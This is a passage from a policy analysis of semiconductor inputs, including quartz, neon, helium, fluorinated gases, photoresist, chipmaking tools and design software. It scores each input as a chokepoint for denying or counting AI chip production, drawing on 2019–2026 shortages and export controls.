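Suppose each crucible grows one ingot with 1.5 metres of usable length, and each wafer takes up 1.1 millimetres of it, including the material lost to sawing and polishing. That gives about 1,360 wafers per crucible, or roughly 1,000 after rejects. Suppose also that a crucible contains 60 kilograms of quartz, all of it from Spruce Pine, although only the inner layer needs to come from there.

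| 2025 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 0.4 million | 0.4 million |
| Interposer wafers | 0.55 million | 0.55 million |
| HBM wafers | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Total | 4.25 million | 7.45 million |
| Share of world wafer output | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Crucibles | 4,250 | 7,450 |
| Quartz | 255 tonnes | 447 tonnes |

Even on the high estimate, all the AI chips in the world would need only about 450 tonnes of quartz a year. That would fit in fewer than 20 shipping containers and cost $9 million at $20,000 a tonne, the highest price Goodin gives for any recent year. If a crucible produced only 300 wafers, the chips would need about 1,500 tonnes, but their share of the total would stay the same.

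A small general stock therefore becomes a large one if a government reserves it for AI chips. Take a state whose AI chips use 6.3% of its wafers, and which holds six months' supply of crucibles when a ban begins:

0.5 years ÷ 0.063 ≈ 7.9 years

The makers of phones, cars and solar panels would have gone without quartz for more than seven years by the time the AI chip makers ran out. Smuggling 6.3% of the state's normal supply would keep AI chip production going indefinitely. The state could also import finished wafers, so a quartz ban would achieve little unless wafer makers in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea joined it.

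A market would ration crucibles in much the same way without a government order. On these assumptions, the quartz for one wafer costs about $1.20, while TSMC charges around $17,500 for a finished 5 nm wafer. If a shortage made quartz a hundred times more expensive, the AI chip maker would pay about $120 more per wafer, less than 1% of that price. Solar manufacturers could not afford the same increase in quartz prices.

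At those prices, even poor substitutes become affordable. Goodin says cultured quartz, which factories already grow for electronic timers, can replace high-purity quartz, though few companies use it this way because of the cost. At about $200 a kilogram, it would add only $12 to the cost of each wafer. China supplied 89% of American imports of these crystals between 2021 and 2024. The crystals grow in hot, alkaline water, so a crucible maker would first have to remove hydroxyl and sodium. That process might take years to perfect, but a state with eight years of stock could wait.

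AI chips are taking a growing share of wafers. TechInsights' *Wafer Demand Forecast Summary Q3 2025 Update* (2025) puts all DRAM, including HBM, at 16% of wafer demand, rising to nearly 21% by 2030. Even if every DRAM wafer became HBM and AI chips took all of today's leading-edge logic, AI chips would use about a quarter of wafers. A stock that would last the whole industry six months would then cover two years of AI chip production.

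### Counting with quartz

Crucibles are even less useful for counting. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. Its chips need roughly 330 logic wafers, 360 interposer wafers and 1,300 memory wafers, all of which two crucibles could supply. On the same assumptions, chipmakers worldwide use around 118,000 crucibles a year, and the solar industry uses many more. A verifier who lost track of one in a thousand of the chipmakers' crucibles would miss enough silicon for almost 600,000 H100s a year.

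Governments cannot yet track the quartz itself. In *Silicon Security*, a memo for the Bull Moose Project, an American policy group, Daniel Bring writes that the United States lacks the trade data and product codes needed to monitor its quartz exports. Goodin could not give a reliable figure for imports or exports because the two customs codes that cover high-purity quartz also cover other sand and quartz. Bring proposes asking the government committee that sets these codes to create new ones.

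Separate export codes would also make an export ban easier to write. In August 2026 BIS ordered American sellers of battery and tungsten scrap to sell only to US buyers unless it granted an exception. Steptoe's *BIS issues temporary export allocation requirements for black mass and tungsten scrap* (2026) explains that the rule identifies the goods by their export codes. A similar rule for quartz would currently either cover ordinary sand as well or have to define the goods by purity, which customs officers could check only with laboratory tests.

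### Quartz on the five tests

| Test | Evidence | Denial | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | About 4–6% of chip wafers, and less if solar is included | Very weak: other industries run out first | Very weak |
| Units per chip | Around 1,000 wafers per crucible, by assumption | Little importance | Very weak: two crucibles can supply 10,000 chips |
| Number of sites | Two companies in one town, plus a modest Russian supply | Good for mines, but some stock is abroad | Of little use, since most crucibles go to other products |
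| Substitution time against stockpile cover | No Chinese supply for the inner layer by September 2026; months of general stock could cover years of AI chips | Weak, despite slow substitution | Little importance |
| Leakage | Under 20 containers a year would supply every AI chip; no separate trade code | Very weak | Serious |

High-purity quartz is a chokepoint for the chip industry as a whole but a poor one for AI chips. A long ban could badly damage a country's solar and electronics industries, but a government determined to keep making AI chips could protect their production almost completely. Monitoring a single packaging plant would give a verifier more information than monitoring every quartz mine.

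## Specialty gases and process chemicals

A fab uses up gases and liquid chemicals every day, whereas its machines last for years. Cutting off a chemical could therefore stop production much sooner than a ban on new machines, and a verifier might be able to tell from delivery records how busy the fab is. The usual candidates are neon, helium, nitrogen trifluoride, tungsten hexafluoride, hydrogen fluoride and photoresist. Since 2019 a war, an accident or a government order has interrupted the supply of each one, so there is good evidence of how chipmakers cope with shortages.

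### Neon and the war in Ukraine

DUV lithography machines get their light from lasers whose gas is more than 95% neon. The neon doesn't react, but the mixture gradually becomes contaminated, so operators keep replacing some of it. EUV machines make their light differently and need no neon. Steelworks can collect neon as a by-product when they extract oxygen from air, and other companies then purify it. Neon keeps for years in a sealed cylinder.

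Before 2022, Russian steelworks collected much of the world's crude neon, and two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified it. Both stopped when Russia invaded. Reuters calculated that they had made 45% to 54% of the neon used in chipmaking. The price of neon in China had already quadrupled, from about 400 yuan a cubic metre in October 2021 to more than 1,600 in late February 2022.

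No major chipmaker reported stopping a fab for lack of neon. Many had built up stocks and found extra suppliers after Russia's annexation of Crimea caused a price spike in 2014. ASML got less than 20% of its neon from Ukraine. Chinese producers sold more abroad, and the South Korean steelmaker POSCO had begun collecting neon shortly before the war. According to EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, the 2022 shortage pushed South Korea to diversify its suppliers and produce more at home. By October 2022, SK Hynix was buying about 40% of its neon from South Korean producers.

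In 2024, after prices had fallen back, SK Hynix and the gas company TEMC announced a system that recovers roughly three-quarters of the neon leaving lithography machines. South Korea had replaced a large part of its neon imports in less than a year because it already had the steelworks. China has the world's largest steel industry, so a neon ban would have little effect there.

### Helium and the war with Iran

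Fabs blow helium against the back of the wafer to carry away the heat from etching. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) found no affordable substitute, although a fab can redesign equipment to use less. Companies extract helium from natural gas, mainly in the United States, Qatar and Russia. Helium leaks from ordinary containers at about 1% a day, according to the research firm IDTechEx, so a container would lose about half its helium in ten weeks. Underground salt caverns can store it for much longer.

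In March 2026 Iranian attacks stopped production at Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas complex, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) puts Qatar's 2025 helium output at 63 million cubic metres, a third of the world total. Taiwan was especially exposed because it bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). China and South Korea each bought more than half of their helium from Qatar, according to QFC's *Helium under pressure*. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, said the effects of shortages would begin within a few weeks.

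Helium spot prices more than doubled after the Middle East supply shock, but TSMC, Infineon and STMicroelectronics all reported little or no effect by late June (Petroni and Orru, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*). They cite a Moody's analyst who says chip companies use only about a quarter of the world's helium and can outbid nearly everyone else for it. Storage caverns also hold more than a year's supply for the chip industry. By mid-July the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In November Marketplace still knew of no fab that had shut down, though one supplier had rationed helium to Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker.

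Governments began protecting their own helium supplies. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) describes Russian export controls in April and the American decision to list helium as a critical material in October. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

AI chips would be the last product affected by a helium shortage. If every wafer took the same amount of helium, the 4% to 6% of wafers that go into AI chips would use 1% to 2% of the world's supply, or 2 to 3 million cubic metres a year. Qatar used to produce that much in less than three weeks. Advanced wafers go through more steps and probably need more helium than average, but even five times that amount would be less than a tenth of world supply. Trivium China's *Beyond export controls* predicts that suppliers would come under pressure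 in a long shortage to favour medical scanners, defence and the leading national chipmakers over smaller fabs.

### Fluorinated gases and Chinese tungsten

Fabs use nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃) to clean their deposition chambers. A plasma breaks the gas apart, and the freed fluorine strips leftover film from the walls. Hydrogen fluoride (HF), used as a liquid acid or a gas, removes silicon oxide from the wafer. Tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆) reacts with hydrogen at the wafer surface to deposit a tungsten film that connects the transistors to the wiring. NF₃ and WF₆ keep for a year or more in cylinders. The purest HF slowly picks up impurities from its container, so fabs usually hold only a few months' supply.

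Manufacturers make all three from fluorspar, a mineral that comes mostly from China. WF₆ also needs tungsten, and China produces over 80% of the world's supply.

Japan's NF₃ industry was shrinking before any government interfered. An August 2025 fire at Kanto Denka's Shibukawa plant damaged an NF₃ line and disrupted WF₆ output, according to the newsletter Global Semi Research. Mitsui Chemicals halted production in March 2026 and left the business, which made Kanto Denka the only Japanese producer. Gas Review's *Mitsui Chemicals withdraws from NF3 business* attributes the withdrawal to South Korean competition and the decline of Japanese flat-panel makers, which also use the gas. South Korea and China now make most of the world's NF₃.

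China deliberately interrupted the supply of tungsten. It restricted exports in February 2025 and tightened the restrictions against Japan in January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan. By April, Japan's tungsten imports from China had fallen to half their 2025 average. China also makes WF₆, and its exports of the gas to Japan dropped to zero in February 2026, according to SMM's *Tungsten Hexafluoride Exports Declined 38.9% YoY, January-February 2026* (2026). By June, a kilogram cost more than 1,700 yuan ($251) in China, three times as much as a year earlier, according to *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026).

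Kanto Denka and Central Glass, Japan's two WF₆ makers, warned South Korean customers that their stocks would run out around the middle of the year. Together they had produced 2,000 to 2,200 of the 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes made worldwide each year, according to TrendForce's *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens* (2026). Both would stop production on 1 July, according to *Targeted cut* (Heinlein, 2026). The gas was still available two weeks later, according to *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* (Bazilian, Matisek and Owens, 2026).

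The restriction hurt Japan's gas makers more clearly than it hurt chipmakers. Heinlein found that Chinese tungsten still reached South Korea, where companies also make WF₆, and TrendForce puts Chinese capacity at about 4,500 tonnes, nearly half of world supply. But building a new plant and getting customers to approve its gas takes 18 to 24 months. *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* (Liu, 2026) reported in September that new memory fabs were still pushing up demand.

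A ban on WF₆ would give other governments little leverage over China, which controls the tungsten and sells the gas to TSMC and Samsung. China's weakness is in the purest grades. In April, TrendForce's *Potential Supply Disruptions of Tungsten Hexafluoride from Japan* (2026) reported that customers were still testing Chinese gas for 7 nm chips.

### Japan's controls on South Korea

On 4 July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of HF, photoresist or fluorinated polyimide, a tough transparent plastic for folding phone screens. Each licence could take up to 90 days. The photoresist control covered only the newest kind, used in EUV machines. Japan cited security, but the two countries were also arguing over South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour.

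South Korean trade figures show how differently the three materials responded:

- **Hydrogen fluoride.** Japan's share of imports fell from about 42% in 2018 to about 8% in 2022. The local company Soulbrain expanded its production of high-purity acid, and SK Materials started making the gas in June 2020.
- **Photoresist.** Japan's share fell only from about 93% to 77%.
- **Fluorinated polyimide.** Japan's share fell from about 45% to 33%. South Korean trade officials had put it as high as 94% in early 2019, probably because they used a narrower customs category.

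HF was the easiest to replace because South Korean firms already purified it for less demanding uses. But the import figures cover every grade, so they can't show whether the most sensitive steps still depend on Japanese acid.

The photoresist figures overstate South Korea's independence from Japan, because some of the replacements were Japanese products made outside Japan. Samsung bought EUV resist from Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR has a joint venture. Tokyo Ohka, another Japanese maker, had a plant in South Korea. Taipei Times (2019) reported that only Tokyo Ohka, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical then supplied high-quality EUV resist, while the local firm Dongjin Semichem made resist for coarser patterns. Dongjin's EUV resist passed Samsung's tests in late 2021, more than two years after the controls began.

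No South Korean fab stopped production. Japan approved its first EUV resist shipment within about five weeks and lifted the controls in March 2023. The episode is therefore good evidence of how South Korea responded to the threat of a cutoff, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened to Samsung if the resist had stopped arriving.

### Photoresist for the finest patterns

A machine spins a very thin layer of liquid photoresist onto the wafer. Where light strikes the resist, it releases a little acid. Baking lets the acid change the plastic in the resist so that a developer solution can wash it away. The remaining resist protects the wafer during etching. Small faults in the liquid become faults in the circuit, and the margin for error shrinks as the circuit lines get finer.

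Resist has fewer leading makers than the gases do, and the main ones are Japanese. Tokyo Ohka began developing resist in 1962, and Mizuho Bank names JSR, Sumitomo Chemical, Fujifilm and Shin-Etsu among the Japanese firms that followed. A Japanese state-backed fund bought JSR in 2024. Japan could therefore cut off most of the world's advanced resist with little help from other governments, except over the plants in Belgium and South Korea.

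High-end resist also expires within three to six months, according to an article relayed by TrendForce, so no stockpile can last longer than that. A state with six months' worth of quartz crucibles could reserve them for AI chips and keep making those chips for nearly eight years. Reserving resist this way wouldn't work, because whatever the fab saved would expire by the following year. Cold storage and a tolerance for more defects might extend the limit somewhat.

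A replacement photoresist takes a long time to approve because chipmakers tune their exposure, baking and etching to one formula. Even an established supplier has to notify customers before changing an ingredient. Japan gets over 40% of its naphtha, the oil product used to make resist solvents, from the Middle East, and TrendForce describes this requirement as a hurdle for Japanese firms that might buy the solvents from South Korea or China instead. Chipmakers have reason to be cautious, since a bad batch of resist chemicals in early 2019 spoiled so many wafers at TSMC that the company lost about $550 million in revenue that quarter.

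The best evidence of what a shortage would do to China comes from 2021, when Shin-Etsu paused deliveries because of production problems. A commentator quoted by Asia Times said that after Chinese fabs ran out, SMIC's efficiency fell by 20% and the memory maker Yangtze Memory delayed shipments. He did not say how he measured efficiency, and the companies published no such figure. Still, his account describes damage to production, which the neon and helium shortages did not cause.

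It is less certain whether Japan has deliberately used this power. Asia Business Daily reported in December 2025 that Japan had effectively halted resist shipments to China. TrendForce relayed doubts about similar rumours, which named Canon and Nikon as suppliers although they make lithography machines. Neither article gave shipment figures. Meanwhile, China opened an anti-dumping investigation in January 2026 into dichlorosilane, a gas that Japanese firms sell for making thin films on chips. By September it was charging importers deposits of up to 99.2%, according to Fortune's *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (2026). Such a duty would be pointless if the trade had already stopped, so Japan was evidently still selling some chip chemicals to China.

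China made about 10% of its own resist in 2024 and is aiming for 40% in 2026, but most of that is for older processes. The Chinese company Kehua has developed resist for 45 nm chips. People in the Chinese industry quoted by BCCCI expect a ban to speed up domestic production, as they think Japan's controls did in South Korea. South Korea's experience supports this view for hydrogen fluoride, but only weakly for resist.

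A ban on resist sales to China should cover resist for immersion DUV machines, which SMIC needs for its 7 nm chips. Banning EUV resist would be of little use because China has no EUV machines. The main weakness of a ban on immersion resist is smuggling, because fabs need so little. If SMIC made 20,000 wafers of 7 nm chips a month, with 40 immersion layers on each and 2 millilitres of resist per layer, it would need 1,600 litres a month, or about 420 one-gallon bottles. But smugglers would have to keep the bottles cold and deliver fresh ones every few months, and the fab could not easily complain to the maker about a bad batch.

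### Estimating output from deliveries

A verifier who knew how much of a gas or chemical a fab used on each wafer could estimate its output:

wafers = (deliveries + opening stock − closing stock) ÷ (use per wafer × (1 − recycled share))

Recycling can badly distort estimates of wafer output based on gas purchases. A fab that recovers 73% of its neon buys about a quarter as much as one that recovers none, so a verifier who didn't know about the recycling would miss almost three-quarters of the wafers. A fab could also install a recycling system after inspectors had measured its normal consumption, then expand production without buying more gas. Helium recovery creates the same problem.

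The product mix matters as much. Flash memory stores data in stacked layers, and TrendForce notes that a 200-layer design needs around 200 rounds of tungsten deposition. If, for example, a flash wafer takes 200 grams of WF₆ and a DRAM wafer takes 40, ten tonnes would be enough for 50,000 flash wafers or 250,000 DRAM wafers, and some of the DRAM could become HBM. Recipes also change. *As AI drives demand for advanced chips, molybdenum gains attention* (Pan and Cao, 2026) describes memory makers replacing tungsten with molybdenum, which would reduce a fab's WF₆ purchases while its output stayed the same.

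Resist gives a cleaner signal. Fabs don't recycle it into new resist and can't stockpile it for long, and each type works with only one kind of light. EUV resist deliveries would therefore set a rough upper limit on the number of EUV exposures. But the limit covers every product the fab makes, so a small percentage error in the total can be a large one for AI chips, as with a count of leading-edge wafers. The roughly 330 logic wafers needed for a hidden site of 10,000 H100s would use only about 13 litres of resist, assuming 2 millilitres per layer and 20 EUV layers per wafer.

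Delivery records are more useful for finding a fab than for counting its chips. Regular deliveries of fresh advanced resist to an address with no declared fab would be hard to explain. Inspectors would also have a reason to visit a declared fab if its resist deliveries rose sharply while its reported output stayed flat. Neither check would catch a state that makes its own resist in secret.

### Results of the five tests

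The AI shares below are rough estimates, since nobody publishes them, and they assume AI wafers use somewhat more of each input than ordinary wafers.

| Input | AI share | Units per chip | Number of sites | Substitution time against stockpile cover | Leakage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | Very low | Varies with recycling | Many possible, wherever there are large steelworks | Under a year to replace much of it; keeps for years | Easy to ship in cylinders | Denial very weak; counting very weak |
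| Helium | A few per cent | Varies with recycling | Few countries, with large caverns | No good substitute, but large stocks and other sellers | AI chips need very little | Denial weak; counting very weak |
| Nitrogen trifluoride | Low | Varies with cleaning routine | Mainly South Korea and China | China makes its own | Little importance | Denial very weak; counting very weak |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | Low | Varies with product and recipe | Few companies, half of capacity in China | 18–24 months for a new plant; China holds the tungsten | Little importance against China | Denial weak, except by China; counting weak |
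| Hydrogen fluoride | Low | Varies with process | Several countries | About a year for South Korea; stocks of a few months | Moderate volumes | Denial weak; counting very weak |
| Advanced photoresist | Roughly a tenth | Fairly steady for a known process | A few mainly Japanese companies | Two years or more; stocks expire within months | Small volumes, but needs cold and constant resupply | Denial strong at first; counting weak, useful as an alarm |

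## Other chipmaking tools, spare parts and design software

A ban on spare parts and repairs could gradually degrade a state's existing factories, which would keep running under a ban on new machines alone. The effect of either ban depends on how well the state's own toolmakers can supply substitutes.

### What the machines do

Lithography prints the pattern, and other machines turn it into transistors and wires. Deposition machines add thin films, and etching machines cut the pattern into them. The finest cuts need dry etching, in which charged particles from a plasma strike the wafer almost vertically and cut trenches with straight sides. Ion implanters fire charged atoms, such as boron, into the silicon to change how well it conducts, and rapid heating then repairs the damage this does to the crystal. Inspection machines scan the wafer with light or electrons to find defects. Without them,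 engineers struggle to learn why dies fail, so yields improve slowly.

American and Japanese companies dominate most of these markets. The shares below come from Lin and date from about 2021.

| Machine | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dry etching of conductors | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US) | 84% |
| Dry etching of insulators | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 60% |
| Plasma deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US) | 91% |
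| Rapid heating | Applied Materials, Mattson, Veeco (US) | 90% |
| Resist coating and developing | Screen, Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 96% |

The United States is also the main source of ion implanters, and the American company KLA leads in inspection. These shares are based on where companies are located, so Mattson counts as American even though a Beijing state-backed investor has owned it since 2016.

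### How far China has caught up

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of a bill in the US Congress, Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the standard that advanced chips need. They may process wafers more slowly, and their makers could not quickly build enough to replace a whole fleet. The Chinese company AMEC supplied etchers for TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm lines, but Lin notes that TSMC did not use them for the finest features.

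For AI logic, the biggest gaps after lithography are in inspection, ion implantation and the machines that coat and develop resist for the finest patterns. For HBM, they also include making the deep holes for its vertical wires and the tall, narrow capacitors in which DRAM stores data.

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has roughly doubled in four years. The spending figures in the next table come from the research firm MIR, as reported in ifeng's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). The figure for installed machines comes from Wang's *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (2026).

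| Chinese-made share of | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on machines that process wafers | 10% (2021) | 21% |
| Spending on etching machines | 10% (2021) | 37% |
| Spending on cleaning machines | 23% (2021) | 30% |
| Spending on packaging and test machines | 19% (2021) | 36% |
| Machines installed at fabs in China | about 25% (2024) | about 35% |

*中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) cites the Chinese research firm JW Insights, which put the Chinese share of equipment in 2025 at 23% by spending and 35% by installation. Chinese machines are generally cheaper, which probably explains much of the difference. In early 2026 the Chinese share was still below 25% in inspection and ion implantation, according to ifeng.

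Sales figures from outside China show the same shift. The five largest Japanese toolmakers sold 12% less to China in the year to March 2026, their first decline, although China's total spending on machines barely changed in 2025. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) found that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in 2025 in ion implanters, deposition, etching and cleaning, but lost share in every major category of packaging and test equipment. Those losses can be consistent with MIR's 36% because Tavenner looks at the world market, where spending on AI packaging outside China has grown quickly.

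Part of the shift comes from an unpublished government rule. Chipmakers seeking approval to build or expand a plant must show that at least half of its equipment is Chinese, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they relax the requirement for advanced production lines because Chinese suppliers can't yet fully equip them. One of Reuters' sources, quoted by GDN Online, said the eventual aim is 100% Chinese equipment.

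The flash memory maker YMTC plans to exceed the minimum by buying up to 70% of the machines for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, according to Wang (2026), *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*. Its most advanced products still depend on foreign machines. Nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers raised revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) found that most did not improve their gross margins.

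### Spare parts and servicing

A chipmaking machine is easier to trace than a chemical because it is large, costs millions of dollars, carries a serial number, and usually needs the maker's engineers to install it. But the machines a state already owns are in effect a stockpile, which outsiders can reduce only by withholding parts and repairs.

Tokyo Electron and ASML keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to replace worn parts and recalibrate machines. American law already bars Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from doing this at advanced fabs in China, but Dutch and Japanese rules allow it. Estimates vary widely of what would happen if the Dutch and Japanese companies withdrew their engineers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports a ban on this work, argues that a ban could make Huawei's lithography machines obsolete "within a few years". ChinaTalk reports that some experts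 expect advanced machines to stop within one year, but it doubts this estimate. Most of the engineers are Chinese and would probably stay, perhaps working for the fabs at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace, although unauthorised suppliers already sell many of them, and the Chinese company RSLaser could supply some of the lasers for lithography machines.

A simple model shows why the speed matters. If a fab starts with N machines of its scarcest type, and each year loses a fraction f of those still working because it can't repair them, then:

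machines working after t years = N × (1 − f)ᵗ

Suppose N is 100 and f is 30%. The fab has 70 working machines after one year, 49 after two and 24 after four. If AI chips take a quarter of its output and get priority, their production starts to fall only after about four years, or after about 18 months if f is 60%. Nobody has published a reliable value for f, and a fab can lower it by stripping broken machines for parts.

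Two past cases suggest that withdrawing toolmakers' support does the most damage while a plant is still being set up. In October 2018 the United States put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on its Entity List, and American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from its new plant, which had not reached volume production. Within months the company was reportedly preparing to stop work. YMTC already had a working factory when it lost its American engineers in October 2022. It reportedly laid off about a tenth of its staff, but it kept producing and is now equipping its fourth factory. However, YMTC could still turn to Dutch and Japanese suppliers, so its survival doesn't show what a joint ban would do.

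### The proposals of April 2026

Congress is considering such a joint ban. On 2 April 2026 Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, and Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim sponsored a Senate version. The act would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies through the foreign direct product rule, which it already uses for HBM. According to Kim's office, the restrictions would cover every facility run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC.

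The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. Baumgartner's revised text for that meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 240 days, with a possible extension of 60, and expires after five years. Each year, American agencies would review which machines are chokepoints, based partly on whether China or another "country of concern" makes comparable ones in high volume. They would also consider components such as the lasers in lithography machines, the generators that power plasma, and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place. Controls on components could also slow Chinese toolmakers that buy them abroad.

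The eight-month deadline is a weakness. Chinese companies had only slightly longer between the first signs of the HBM ban and its announcement, and they used that time to stockpile. The revised text reflects the same risk for machines, since any extension would require officials to explain how they were preventing stockpiling.

The Dutch government opposes the bill, although it has restricted exports of some DUV machines since 2023. Its foreign ministry called measures that reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". ASML earned nearly a third of its 2025 revenue in China, and its finance chief argues that a ban would help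 Chinese toolmakers develop faster. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, but it also still allows servicing. The bill would affect Japan's Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon.

Allies have refused to comply before. In 1982 the Reagan administration used sanctions to try to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the United States dropped the sanctions within months. According to ChinaTalk, a similar defeat is less likely now because the allies have negotiated over chip tools for years and already accept some American jurisdiction over them.

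Supporters have tied the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego said the chip bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). As of 8 December Congress had not passed the chip bill, and the Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to lobby against it.

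### The design software cut-off of 2025

Chip designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange billions of transistors and check that a fab can make the design. Lin puts the American share of this market at 96%. The main suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which is based in the United States but has a German owner.

In late May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA that they needed licences to supply chip design software to China. Until then it had mainly restricted software for gate-all-around transistors, which the newest processes use. Synopsys, which earned about 16% of its revenue in China, told its staff there to stop sales and services and withdrew its financial forecasts. Chinese designers could generally keep using the copies they had installed, but lost updates and technical support. Chinese suppliers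 of design software saw an opportunity, and one, UniVista, offered free trials.

BIS lifted the restrictions at the start of July, after about five weeks. It had imposed them in response to China's limits on rare earth exports, and the two governments had agreed to ease both. China was therefore able to use a chokepoint of its own, rare earths, to regain access to the software. The cut-off was too short to show how well Chinese firms could manage without American software, but it had some lasting effect. In September Synopsys said the restrictions had disrupted the start of new chip designs in China.

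Design software is also much easier to smuggle than a machine. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that had bought its products under other names. Design software is useless for counting chips, because a company can make one chip or a million from the same design.

### Results of the five tests

| Input | AI share | Units per chip | Number of sites | Substitution time against stockpile cover | Leakage | Verdict |
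|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Low: they make every kind of chip | Varies with process and speed | Few foreign makers; Chinese makers growing | Inspection and implantation lag; installed machines last for years | Large and numbered, but easy to resell | Denial moderate for expansion, weak for existing output; counting weak alone |
| Parts and servicing | Low | No fixed amount | Few original makers, many unofficial ones | Unknown; YMTC survived losing American support | Small parts are easy to ship | Denial slow and uncertain; counting weak, useful as a check |
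| Design software | Low | None | Three main companies | Chinese tools lag, but installed copies keep working | Easy to copy | Denial weak; no use for counting |

### What a registry of machines would add

A registry would list each machine's maker, model, serial number and location, and record when its owner moved, sold or scrapped it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to watching for new fabs, but expect that controlling equipment and inspecting fabs would take significant effort. The revised MATCH text would be a starting point because it requires annual lists of chokepoint machines and of the most important Chinese fabs, though the machine lists would name models rather than individual machines.

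With a full registry, a verifier could estimate the most wafers a fab could process:

wafers a month = machines × hours × share of time running × wafers per hour ÷ passes per wafer

For example, 100 etchers that each run for 85% of a 720-hour month and process 20 wafers an hour could handle 20,400 wafers if each wafer needs 60 passes. As with lithography, this is only an upper limit on the production of all kinds of chips combined.

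A registry would be more useful for finding secret fabs. On the same figures, one missing etcher could do the etching for 10,000 H100s' worth of logic wafers in under two months. But a secret fab would also need machines for deposition, implantation, cleaning and lithography, so a verifier should worry most when machines of several types disappear together. Orders for spare parts would provide another check, because a machine declared idle shouldn't need many.

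A servicing ban would work against this, because foreign engineers visit the machines regularly and could confirm where they are and whether they are running. A fab that relied on its own engineers and unofficial parts would leave few records abroad. The registry would also need Chinese toolmakers to report their sales, because a registry of only foreign machines would already miss about a third of the machines installed at Chinese fabs.

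## How quickly sanctioned states made their own

News reports are a poor guide to how long a state takes to replace a denied product, because they tend to treat three separate events as the same. The first is a working sample, a single unit that works in a test or a finished product. The second is volume production, when the state consistently makes enough to supply at least its most important users. The third is parity, when the product matches the performance and cost of the best foreign one on sale at the time. Denial stops working once the state reaches volume production, even if it never reaches parity.

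SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip with its third-generation 7 nm process. The process fits in about as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's N6, which dates from 2020, and the chip performs like those in three-year-old Android flagships. Its finest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, compared with 36 for Intel's newest laptop chips. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), which is based on a teardown of the chip, concludes that this comparison is true but cherry-picked. Public debate about Chinese chips often treats a sample, or one good measurement like this, as proof that China has caught up.

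It is easy to make the same mistake about Huawei's plan to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Huawei calculates density by adding up the transistors on several stacked layers and dividing by the area of one layer. By that method, an AMD chip due in 2026 would have 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 295 million for Huawei's chip five years later.

A state far from parity can still make enough units to matter. The Soviet Union never caught up in computing, but it had enough computers for its most important weapons programmes.

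### Soviet chips under CoCom

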